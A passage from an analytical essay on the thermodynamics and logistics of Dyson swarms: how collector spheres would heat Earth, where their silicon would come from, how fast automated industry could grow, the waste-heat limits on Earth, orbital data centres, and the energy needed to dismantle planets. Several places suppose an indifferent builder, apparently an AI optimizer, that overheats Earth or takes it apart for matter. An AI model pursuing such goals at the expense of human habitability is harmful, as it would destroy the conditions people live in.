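The cells would be far hotter without a black coating on the outside. A material can radiate only at wavelengths it can absorb, and an ideal cell with a band gap of 1.3 electronvolts absorbs almost nothing at the long wavelengths where a 400 K object gives off its heat. At 1 AU, the cell would have to reach roughly 1,400 K to radiate away the energy it took in. Real cells radiate somewhat better, but Peters still concluded that the sphere needs a black layer to keep the cells cool enough to work.

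Cooler cells require a larger sphere. A complete black sphere at 1 AU settles at 394 K. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, while radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at R astronomical units the sphere's temperature is

T ≈ 394 K / √R

Wright (2023) derives the same relationship in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Cooling the cells to 300 K would require enlarging the sphere to a radius of 1.7 AU, which triples its area. Halving the temperature takes sixteen times the area, and as much more material if the panels stay equally thick.

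### Why a closed sphere heats Earth

If the builder completes a black sphere just outside Earth's orbit, sunlight still reaches Earth as before. It delivers 1,361 W/m² on the side facing the Sun, or 340 W/m² averaged over the globe.

But the sphere's inner surface, at 394 K or hotter, also radiates inward. Nearly all of that heat lands on another part of the sphere, which absorbs and re-emits it, so the space inside fills with infrared.

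Every part of Earth's surface, day and night, then receives another 1,361 W/m² from the sky. This is four times the average sunlight, because sunlight reaches only one side of Earth and mostly arrives at a slant. Today Earth loses heat by radiating it into a very cold sky, but inside the sphere the sky would be hotter than boiling water.

To find the new temperature, add the two sources of heat, which means adding the fourth powers of their temperatures. A black planet warmed evenly by sunlight alone would be at about 278 K, so inside the sphere it would reach

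(278⁴ + 394⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 416 K

or 143 °C, a rise of 138 K. This agrees well with the 140 K reported in Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. No known microbe grows above about 122 °C.

The agreement also suggests that the reported 140 K of warming is for a complete sphere only slightly larger than Earth's orbit. Universe Today applies that figure to large spheres in general, but the warming falls as the sphere grows.

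| Radius of complete sphere (AU) | Sphere's temperature (K) | Infrared reaching Earth (W/m²) | Earth's warming (K) | Area compared with 1 AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | 1,361 | 138 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 321 | 605 | 81 | 2.3 |
| 2.13 | 270 | 300 | 48 | 4.5 |
| 5.2 (Jupiter's distance) | 173 | 50 | 10 | 27 |
| 9.6 (Saturn's distance) | 127 | 15 | 3 | 92 |

The complete shell that Dyson described, at 2 AU, would warm Earth by about 53 K. A sunshade could not offset this much heat. Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight today, and even at 2.13 AU a complete sphere would send it 300 W/m² of infrared, so Earth would be too hot with all its sunlight blocked.

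Sending energy out of the solar system would reduce Earth's warming, but not by much at the efficiency of solar cells. If the sphere at 1 AU beamed away a quarter of its power, it would cool to about 367 K and still warm Earth by 115 K. At the theoretical limit Wright calculated in his earlier review, it would send away 97% of its power and cool to 160 K, and Earth would warm by only about 7 K.

Physics may also allow a closed sphere that hardly heats Earth. Wright's 2023 paper describes optical circulators, devices that route light differently depending on its direction. With circulators in every collector, the sphere could absorb sunlight on the inside but release its heat only on the outside, while the faint radiation of deep space passed inward. Earth would keep both its daylight and a cold sky. Wright uses circulators to show what the laws of physics permit and doesn't consider using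 them to protect a planet, and nobody has designed one for this purpose.

### The partial swarm at 2.13 AU

Peters's alternative is an incomplete swarm 2.13 AU from the Sun, well beyond Mars's orbit. Panels would cover 22% of a sphere at that distance and contain 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon. They would produce 15.6 × 10^24 W of electricity, about 4% of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 K.

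The swarm would catch 22% of the Sun's light and produce electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output. This requires an efficiency of about 18.5%, which ordinary solar panels already reach. The panels would need about 0.46 kg of silicon per square metre, a layer 0.2 mm thick. Their total area would equal that of a complete sphere at 1 AU. Moving the same panels out to 2.13 AU loses more than three-quarters of the sunlight but avoids most of the warming.

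Earth's warming depends on which side of the panels the heat leaves from. If both sides were black and the panels used their electricity on the spot, the inner sides would send about 37 W/m² to Earth, which would warm it by about 7 K according to the formula above. To keep the warming under 3 K, no more than about a quarter of the heat could leave from the inner sides. This is plausible for Peters's panels because a bare solar cell radiates heat poorly and the black layer is on the outside.

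Inner surfaces that reflect infrared would not reduce Earth's heating in a closed sphere, because the infrared would reflect back and forth between the walls and build up until Earth received as much as it would from black walls. In a swarm that leaves 78% of the sphere open, most of the infrared escapes after one crossing.

A 3 K limit may still be optimistic, because the simple formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. In that formula, a rise of 3 K corresponds to about 15 W/m² of extra infrared, nearly four times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. If each watt from the swarm warmed Earth as much as a watt from carbon dioxide, the rise would be about 11 °C. It would probably be somewhat less, since the upper atmosphere would absorb some of the infrared. A sunshade could offset the 15 W/m² by blocking about 6% of Earth's sunlight.

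The swarm could also light up the night. If the panels scattered 5% of their sunlight in all directions, night on Earth would be about as bright as a well-lit room, over a thousand times brighter than under a full Moon. Smooth panels facing the Sun directly would avoid most of this by reflecting the light back toward it.

### Conflicting reports

News coverage of the paper gives different locations for the complete swarm that heats Earth by 140 K. Universe Today correctly puts it outside Earth's orbit. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts it inside the orbit, and Shaikh's *Kardashev's Curse* puts it near the orbit. A complete swarm inside the orbit would replace Earth's sunlight with infrared from the Sun's direction, not from the whole sky, so it could not produce the 140 K rise in this way.

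Shaikh adds that the heat would vaporize the oceans. At 143 °C, steam from roughly the top 40 metres of water would raise the air pressure enough to stop the rest from boiling. But that much steam would trap more heat, so the temperature could keep rising, and the simple formula can't show where it would stop.

The reports also disagree about whether life would survive. According to Universe Today's headline, Earth would become uninhabitable, but pv magazine reports that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. Peters writes in his abstract that such a sphere could allow life to persist, but that Earth would need temperature control. The headline is right about a complete sphere close to Earth's orbit but wrong about the partial swarm. Even 11 °C of warming would not end all life, though it would be disastrous for people.

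### Finding the silicon

Silicon is one of the four elements that make up about 90% of the rocky planets (Yoshizaki and McDonough, 2020, *Earth and Mars*), but the partial swarm would use more of it than any of the smaller rocky bodies could supply. The swarm's silicon would weigh 1.8 times as much as the Moon and more than fifty times as much as the asteroid belt, based on the masses in *Physicochemical controls on the compositions of the Earth and planets* (Sossi, Hin and colleagues, 2025).

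Most of a rocky planet's accessible silicon is in its mantle, the rock around its metal core. *Can we constrain interior structure of rocky exoplanets from mass and radius* (2015) lists an estimate of 21% silicon for the Martian mantle. The table applies the same percentage to the Moon, Venus and Earth and leaves out any silicon in their cores.

| Body | Silicon outside the core (kg) | Share of what the swarm needs |
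|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.5 × 10^22 | 12% |
| Mars | 1.1 × 10^23 | 82% |
| Venus | 7.5 × 10^23 | 5.7 times as much |
| Earth | 8.5 × 10^23 | 6.5 times as much |

Mercury is harder to estimate because its core may hold a lot of silicon. *The Chemical Composition of Mercury* (2017) includes cases in which silicon makes up 25% of the core. If the mantle were also a quarter silicon, the planet would have about 8 × 10^22 kg of silicon, still less than two-thirds of what the swarm needs.

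The builder could combine silicon from Mars and Mercury, or take about a sixth of Venus's. Taking it from Venus would mean digging up roughly 6 × 10^23 kg of rock, nearly the mass of Mars. Besides Venus, Earth is the only rocky planet with enough silicon by itself, so a design meant to preserve Earth's daylight would still need a lot of the same kind of material that Earth is made of.

Thinner cells would remove most of this demand. A layer of silicon 10 micrometres thick can absorb most of the light a cell can use if its surface is textured to trap light. At that thickness, the swarm would need about 6.5 × 10^21 kg of silicon, less than half the Moon's silicon.

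Thinner cells matter even more for a complete sphere. The table of temperatures shows that the sphere would have to be about as large as Saturn's orbit to keep Earth's warming to 3 K. If its cells were as thick as Peters's, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 kg of silicon, roughly the combined mass of the four rocky planets.

### Inside or outside

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but matching the output of a closer swarm takes far more of them. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is about 30 times as strong as at 2.13 AU, the distance of Peters's swarm. Collectors at Mercury's distance that converted a third of their light, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, could match that swarm's output with about 1/55 of its area. If spread evenly around the Sun, they would also block 12% of Earth's direct sunlight.

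The inner swarm might save much less weight than area, because silicon cells would be too hot to work well so close to the Sun, and heat engines are heavy. With today's engines and radiators, at about 13 kg per square metre, the inner swarm would weigh about half as much as the silicon in Peters's swarm. With much lighter equipment, it could weigh far less.

Wright finds that a builder should place collectors as close to the star as they can survive until there is enough material to catch most of the star's light. Collectors farther out run cooler and more efficiently, but the stronger sunlight near the star more than makes up for this. A builder with limited material and no interest in Earth would therefore start well inside Earth's orbit.

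The same builder might later add collectors outside it. For factories or habitats, Wright finds that several nested spheres can get more use out of the same sunlight, because each outer sphere runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. One of his examples has five spheres, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K. By the formula above, the first two would be at about 0.16 and 1.7 AU, with Earth between them. Earth would lose its daylight and have a hot sky on all sides, and a black planet there would average about 70 °C. Wright finds no advantage in nesting for computing, so a builder interested only in computation would have no reason to add the outer spheres.

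A builder who wanted to preserve Earth's daylight could still put the collectors inside Earth's orbit and leave a moving gap to let sunlight through to Earth. The gap would only slightly reduce the energy collected, but the builder would have to direct nearly all of the collectors' waste heat away from Earth.

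## Industry on Earth and in Earth orbit before any swarm

Whoever builds a swarm will probably start with factories on Earth, because nearly all of today's industry is here. Those factories could heat the planet or cover much of its land before many collectors orbited the Sun. How soon this could happen depends on how fast industry can grow without human workers, and the kind of damage depends mostly on the factories' energy source.

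### How fast automated industry could grow

World energy demand has doubled only about once every 29 years, partly because new factories need workers and nobody can manufacture them. Robots directed by capable AI would remove that limit.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculation in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. If x is a list of every industry's yearly output, the fastest steady growth rate g satisfies

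x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is the goods that industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment industries need to expand at rate g. These uses take all the output, so nothing is left over for people. For example, in an economy with a single product, if 100 machines make 80 new ones a year and 10 of those replace worn-out machines, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 per year and doubles in (ln 2)/0.7 years, or about a year.

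The main assumption is that AI and robots can already do every job. Technology otherwise stays as it is. A robot costs $30,000, and a computer doing 10^15 operations per second can replace a human brain. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as the model includes more costs.

| Costs included so far | Working around the clock with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
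| Robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Harder mining and costlier energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to people | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly. But in the series' own figures, that rise lengthens the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to 18, before the other costs are added. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and an economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double.

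The first doublings would also be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

Industry could grow faster by making better choices among existing methods. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers removing offices and other things that only human workers need, bringing average factories closer to the best ones, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and reviving some older methods. A steel mill in 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots can do the work cheaply. Together, these changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. At that speed, construction delays greatly slow growth, and a long enough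 delay almost entirely determines the growth rate, as the five-year processing time does on Mercury.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar figure by simpler methods. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build things on an atomic scale.

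For the robot stage, the note bases its estimate on US manufacturing in 2022, which added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note mistakenly prints billions). This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which running day and night under better management could cut to a year or less. As a check, the note estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing the work of six people would pay for itself in about five months. Building new factories quickly would cost extra, so this estimate also comes to around a year.

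Forethought expects the robot population to grow faster as robots get cheaper, with its doubling time halving after every one to five doublings. For the eventual limit, it suggests that robots might double in days or weeks, based on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Unlike these animals, robots need computer chips. Epoch AI considers this kind of comparison weak evidence, since nobody knows whether it carries over to machines.

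Chips are also the main worry in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One reader argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back the rest of the economy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories early, but he added that he had not looked into this in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Ordinary shoppers might not, but a state in an arms race could keep ordering more, and an optimizer with the goal of making more machines would need no customers.

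Both estimates are better evidence of what automated industry could do than of what it will do. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview about the series, wrote that the analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

### From fast growth to a swarm

A short doubling time doesn't show how long an economy would need to develop something new. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether people would have spread to the stars if AI raised world output a hundredfold. Economic figures alone aren't enough to tell, and almost nobody has worked out how hard a Dyson swarm would be to develop.

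Epoch AI therefore wants more exploratory engineering that starts from stated assumptions about AI and estimates how long one technology would take. One past success came in 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples to make its case, and that the full record of such predictions might be much worse.

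Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build quickly. The panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, rolled out on the ground and held down with steel staples. They only have to last a year, because in a fast-growing economy most panels are new. With batteries for the night and 1,000 km of power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, compared with about a year for today's solar panels.

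If we also count the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system could double in about 16 days, or up to a month if deliveries are slow. This limit applies only to energy production, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. The design also depends on cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short at around 10^14 W, about five times present energy use, unless the builders found other sources or changed the design.

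### When waste heat would warm Earth

Energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels adds heat to Earth. At present this heat has little effect. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 W, which averages 0.04 W/m² over the whole planet, about a hundredth of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be 1.7 × 10^15 W. That is about 90 times present energy use, or six and a half doublings. For a black planet, whose temperature follows the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, the warming would be

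278 K × (1.01^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 0.7 K

The real Earth would probably warm more. It reflects 30% of its sunlight but would reflect none of the heat from a power station, so the added heat would be about 1.4% of what the planet now absorbs. Extra water vapour and melting ice would amplify the warming. Averaged over the globe, 1.7 × 10^15 W is 3.4 W/m², almost as much as doubling carbon dioxide adds. If each watt warms the planet as much as a watt added by carbon dioxide, Earth would eventually warm by about 2.6 °C.

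| Heat released on Earth (W) | Doublings above present energy use | Share of Earth's sunlight | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^14 | 3 | 0.1% | About 0.2 °C of warming |
| 1.7 × 10^15 | 6.5 | 1% | 0.7 °C by the simple formula, perhaps 2.6 °C in practice |
| 2 to 3 × 10^16 | 10 to 11 | 12% to 18% | The oceans begin to evaporate away |
| 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 | 100% | Earth radiates like a black surface at 45 °C, with the ground much hotter |
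| 4.4 × 10^17 | 14.5 | 250% | Even without a greenhouse effect, the ground reaches 100 °C |

Waste heat would put the oceans at risk well before it equalled sunlight, because a warm, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 300 W/m² to space. Earth now radiates about 240 W/m². Above the limit, extra heat evaporates more water, and the vapour traps more heat.

If the economy doubled every 14 months, as in the table of growth estimates, energy use would rise from its present level to the 1% level, six and a half doublings away, in under eight years. It would reach the range where the oceans are at risk about four or five years later. Accelerating growth would bring both dates forward. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, which is within Forethought's range, six and a half doublings would take about 4.6 years and 13 would take 5.7. Slow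 growth would only postpone the problem, since even at 1% a year the first six and a half doublings take about 450 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats waste heat as a constraint on any Earth-like planet where energy use keeps growing exponentially.

A builder that didn't care about living things could let the planet get hotter, but this would not gain it much time. After the oceans were lost, its power use could double only about four more times before the ground reached 100 °C, at 4.4 × 10^17 W. That is about a billionth of the Sun's output. Radiators raised above the atmosphere could extend this limit somewhat, but a builder that wanted much more power would have to move most of its industry off the planet.

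People might have reason to leave Earth much sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes an automated economy that soon runs up against Earth's limits. The interview's introduction calls waste heat the hardest of these to engineer around, and says it would push industry into space. Shulman points out that there is little need to keep computer chips on Earth, since they could work in orbit and send back their results.

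Competition could delay that move. Binder argues that if one country banned automated industry, another would allow it and grow far richer. Competition would also work against a limit on heat, because each country would keep all the output of its own power stations but share the warming with the rest of the world.

### Solar power takes light and land

Solar panels on the ground avoid much of this heating, because Earth would have absorbed most of the light anyway, but they need a lot of land. The film panels described above would deliver an average of about 40 W/m² at a sunny site, so matching present energy use would take about 475,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Spain. Producing 1.7 × 10^15 W would take 43 million square kilometres, which is 29% of all land and nearly as much as the world's farmland and pasture combined.

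Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would yield about 6 × 10^15 W, a little over eight doublings of present energy use. If the panel area could double every 16 days, it would grow from the size of Spain to all the land in about four and a half months. Shulman, quoted by 80,000 Hours, imagines capturing 5% to 10% of Earth's sunlight. Even 5% is more than all the land could supply at 40 W/m², so this would need better panels or many floating on the sea.

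How much solar panels heat the planet depends on what they cover. Desert sand reflects about a third of the light that hits it, while a dark panel might reflect a tenth. At a site that gets 200 W/m², putting a panel over sand adds roughly 45 W/m² of absorbed sunlight, slightly more than the electricity the panel delivers. Some of that light would not have escaped to space anyway, so the heat added to the planet is a little lower. Still, solar power from bright deserts could warm Earth about as much as fusion would.

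Forests and oceans are already dark, so panels there would add much less heat than panels in deserts, but they would take light from trees or plankton. A builder concerned only with output would have little reason to prefer deserts, apart from their clear skies, and would eventually run out of desert. Panels would then compete with farms for sunlight, even before anything in space blocked it.

Solar panels in space could send power to the ground without using farmland. But they would be no better than fusion at limiting the heat added to Earth, because they would beam down energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

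### The fuel in the oceans

Fusion needs little land and has a great deal of fuel. The easiest kinds use deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. The oceans hold about 4.7 × 10^16 kg of it. Fused completely, each kilogram would release 3.4 × 10^14 joules, so the whole supply would match the Sun's output for

(4.7 × 10^16 kg × 3.4 × 10^14 J/kg) / (3.8 × 10^26 W) ≈ 42,000 seconds

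or about half a day. All the uranium dissolved in seawater, used in reactors that could split every atom, would match about one second.

The deuterium is plenty for industry on Earth. At 1.7 × 10^15 W, it would last around 300 million years, so the planet would overheat long before the fuel ran low. Fusing one part in 4,000 of it would release enough heat to boil the oceans, which some writers fear an AI would do as a side effect of its work. But every 12 hours, a complete swarm would collect as much energy as all the deuterium could supply, and sunlight would keep coming for billions of years.

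Ordinary hydrogen is a much larger store of energy. Fusing all the ordinary hydrogen in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun puts out in eight years, but nobody knows how to build a reactor that can do this. The Sun can fuse ordinary hydrogen only because it is huge and has billions of years.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have started planning to move some computing into orbit. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio links, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites to run AI. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star.

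The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data centre satellites on 25 November 2026. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must launch at least one of the satellites by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. But Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all million. The company has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit. Eight other companies have plans for orbital data centres, but the FCC hasn't approved any of those plans yet.

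The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). If they averaged about 14 metres across, each would have an area of around 1,000 square metres. A million of them would intercept 1.4 × 10^12 W of sunlight and might turn a quarter of it into electricity, about 2% of humanity's present energy use. The fleet would have to double another 48 times to intercept the Sun's full output.

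SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the fleet would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up. This figure doesn't measure the risk of collision, which also depends on how the satellites move. A satellite with an area of 1,000 square metres sweeps through about 650 cubic kilometres a day. If a million of them flew in random directions through the altitude bands in SpaceX's example layout, each would be hit within about four months on average. The layout avoids this by putting satellites in orderly lines, and SpaceX plans to steer them around other objects.

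### How much shade satellites would cast

Earth presents a disc of 128 million square kilometres to the Sun. A million satellites of 1,000 square metres have a total area of 1,000 square kilometres, so if all of them were in front of the planet at once they would block

1,000 / 128,000,000 ≈ 0.0008%

of its sunlight. The real figure would be several times smaller. In SpaceX's example layout, about half the satellites would pass close to the poles. If they follow the line between day and night, as Marcia Smith describes for data centres that want constant sunlight, their shadows would nearly always miss Earth. The other half would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator and spend around a third of their time in front of the planet. Together, the fleet would block roughly 0.00013% of Earth's sunlight.

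The satellites would also radiate heat toward Earth. At their altitude, Earth fills about a quarter of the sky around them, so a satellite that radiated evenly in all directions would send a quarter of its heat to the planet. For the whole fleet this comes to about 3 × 10^11 W, nearly twice the sunlight Earth would lose to their shade. The fleet would therefore warm Earth, but by far too little to measure. Turning the radiators edge-on to Earth would remove most of the effect.

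Blocking 1% of Earth's sunlight would take about 1.3 million square kilometres of collectors, roughly the area of Peru, in front of Earth all the time. That is 1.3 billion satellites of this size. In orbits like SpaceX's 30-degree ones it would take nearly four billion, because each would be in front of Earth only a third of the time. A shade can stay in front of Earth if it sits about 1.5 million km closer to the Sun, near a point where the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth lets it keep pace with the planet. It would need about a fifth more area there, because the Sun looks slightly wider than Earth from that distance, so some of the light the shade blocked would have missed Earth anyway.

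Blocking 1% of sunlight would offset most of the warming since the industrial revolution, so somebody might want to do it on purpose. Data centres in low orbit would do this badly, because in the 30-degree orbits, satellites that radiated heat evenly would send back to Earth almost four-fifths as much energy as they blocked. Mirrors that reflected the sunlight into space would work far better, but they couldn't use it to run computers.

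Regulators may not be watching for either effect. The FCC ruled that impacts on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, according to Marcia Smith. SpaceX had argued that US environmental law does not cover operations in space, and that other agencies already review its launches. A gap in oversight would make no difference to Earth's sunlight at a million satellites, but it could matter after another ten doublings in their number.

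A fleet could grow much larger than that without shading Earth. The ring above the line between day and night, from 500 to 2,000 km up, receives more than half as much sunlight as the whole planet. Filling it would take about 16 doublings of SpaceX's planned fleet. But if the collectors radiated heat equally in all directions, almost a quarter of it would reach Earth, adding about 45 W/m² averaged over the globe, enough to put the oceans at risk. Moving the collectors to the Moon's distance would nearly eliminate this heating, because from there Earth fills about one part in 14,500 of the sky.

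## Taking Earth itself apart

Industry could ruin Earth's climate and still leave nearly all of the planet's rock in place. Dismantling Earth is a far larger job, and collecting sunlight wouldn't require it, because a complete swarm of thin collectors could weigh less than half as much as the asteroid belt. A builder would have a reason to dismantle Earth only if it had a use for much more matter than that.

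### What each body costs

Dividing a body's binding energy by its mass gives the average energy it takes to remove a kilogram:

U/M = (3/5) GM/R

Among bodies of equal density, the energy needed to lift each kilogram away rises with the square of the radius. The last column of the table applies the same heat limit as for Mercury. It assumes that the surface stays at 2,000 K and keeps its full area, and that each joule spent on lifting also releases a joule of heat at the surface.

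| Body | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (J) | Energy per kilogram (MJ) | Equivalent solar output | Years at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10^20 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.08 | 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.7 | 5 minutes | 115 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.4 | 78 minutes | 840 |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^30 | 7.6 | 3.5 hours | 1,200 |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^32 | 32 | 4.7 days | 12,000 |
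| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 37.5 | 6.8 days | 15,000 |

Dismantling Earth would take more energy per kilogram than dismantling any other rocky body in the solar system, about seven times as much as Mercury. But Earth holds about half the matter in the rocky planets, and Venus, which holds most of the rest, would take only 14% less energy per kilogram. Mercury, Mars, the Moon and the asteroids together have less than a fifth of Earth's mass. A builder who needed more would have to use Venus, Earth or the giant planets. Jupiter's binding energy is about 1,100 megajoules per kilogram.

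Dismantling a planet takes energy to break up its material as well as to overcome its gravity. In his calculations, Bradbury conservatively allowed enough energy to break every atomic bond, which for quartz is about 31 megajoules per kilogram. If the same amount is added for every body, Earth takes less than twice as much energy per kilogram to dismantle as Mercury.

### How long it would take

In the message that Leitl answered in 1999, Bradbury estimated that a complete swarm could dismantle everything except Jupiter and Saturn in about 12 years. Uranus and Neptune would take nearly all of that time, since together they have about 130 times Earth's binding energy. Earth would take roughly a month. If every joule used to lift material also left a joule of heat behind, dismantling Earth in a month would heat the ground to about 40,000 K.

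At 2,000 K, dismantling Earth takes about 15,000 years, 18 times as long as Mercury, because the time grows with the cube of the radius for planets of equal density. Allowing for Earth's surface to shrink during the work raises the time to about 26,000 years at 2,000 K and about 410,000 years at 1,000 K.

Earth's own heat would make it hard to keep the work site cool. Rock 100 km down is at about 1,300 °C, and much of the mantle would melt as removing the rock above it lowered the pressure. The launchers would soon have to work on very hot or molten ground, however little heat they produced.

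Several changes could shorten the schedule, though some help less than they would on Mercury:

- **Efficiency.** Machinery that wasted only a ninth of a joule for each joule of lifting would cut 26,000 years to about 2,800.
- **Hot cargo.** For the launched rock to carry away all the waste heat, the machinery would have to be 97% efficient on average, compared with 84% on Mercury.
- **Radiators.** To finish in a century at 1,000 K, the builder would need panels with about 2,500 times Earth's surface area. At 10 kg per square metre they would weigh only two millionths as much as the planet, but pumps would have to move 7 × 10^22 W of heat up to them.
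- **Catching rock from orbit.** The passing satellites in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* would hit rock at about 11 km/s on Earth. To warm by no more than 1,000 degrees, each would have to weigh about 125 times as much as its catch, compared with 18 times on Mercury. The builder would also have to remove the air first.

In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson describes spinning Earth until its equator flies away. This would also put much of the machinery in orbit.

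Bradbury's other idea was to boil the planet and condense the vapour on thin surfaces far from it. For Mercury he pictured a sphere of condensers about 100,000 km in radius, handling around 10^17 kg per second. Earth's vapour wouldn't get that far, because the average iron atom at 3,000 K moves at about 1 km/s and needs 11 km/s to escape. Bradbury also suggested ionizing the vapour and firing it out through particle accelerators. This would work on any planet, but the machinery would again have to deal with the heat.

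Dismantling Earth would probably take tens of thousands of years with launchers on the ground and no large radiators. Finishing in a few centuries is physically possible with enormous radiators, or with most of the work done in space.

### What a builder would want the matter for

Once a swarm catches all of the Sun's light, more matter can't bring in more power, but it can help the swarm get more use out of the power it has, mainly by providing larger and colder radiators.

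The other rocky planets and the Moon together weigh nearly the same as Earth, so adding Earth to a sphere made from them would almost exactly double its mass. By Wright's scaling, that would speed up computing by about 19%. At the 1 kg per square metre that Bradbury assumed for collectors and radiators, the sphere would have a radius of 4.6 AU and a temperature of 184 K without Earth, or 6.5 AU and 155 K with it.

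The gain from taking Earth apart would be smaller if the builder could also use the giant planets. Sandberg estimates that 3% of Jupiter's mass is usable, which is about 9.5 Earth masses. With that material already in the sphere, adding Earth's would speed up computing by only about 2%. Sparing Earth's matter would still slow this builder's computing over a thousand times as much as leaving a moving gap for Earth's sunlight.

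The energy needed would not deter such a builder. Lifting Earth's material, refining it at 80 megajoules per kilogram and moving it into orbits 6.5 AU from the Sun would take roughly 600 megajoules per kilogram, including waste. For the whole planet, that is about 110 days of the Sun's output, and computing 19% faster would make up for it in under two years.

Most of this energy goes into moving the material away from the Sun, which changes the order in which planets are worth dismantling. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury and carrying it out to 6.5 AU takes at least 1,080 megajoules, compared with about 410 from Earth and 230 from Mars. Material for a large, cold sphere would therefore take less energy to supply from Earth than from Mercury. Light pressure could move the material without using the swarm's power, but at 1 kg per square metre the trip from Earth's orbit would take about 1,400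 years.

A builder that ran machinery instead of computers would gain less from a colder sphere. According to Wright, a sphere at about 1 AU could turn at most 95% of the sunlight into useful work. A sphere cold enough to halve the remaining 5% loss would take sixteen times the mass.

Data storage needs matter more than power. A builder that wanted as much memory, or as many copies of some object, as possible would get twice as much from twice the matter. If it could use only the rocky planets, taking Earth would roughly double what it had.

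Space probes would require very little matter. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed six hours of the Sun's output for launching them, enough to accelerate at most 6 × 10^14 kg to half the speed of light, or a ten-billionth of Earth's mass.

### Nested shells

Bradbury's best-known proposal for using this much matter is the matrioshka brain, a computer made of several swarms nested around a star like Russian dolls. *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* (Toohey, 2026) dates the idea to 1997. *Reversible computing & MBrains* explains that each swarm runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The outermost would be nearly as cold as interstellar space.

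Nesting doesn't help an ideal computer, because the number of operations a shell can do depends on how much the energy cools as it passes through. If light arrives at the star's temperature T* and leaves a shell at T₁, the rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T*. A second shell that takes in this heat and releases it at T₂ adds 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The total is

(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

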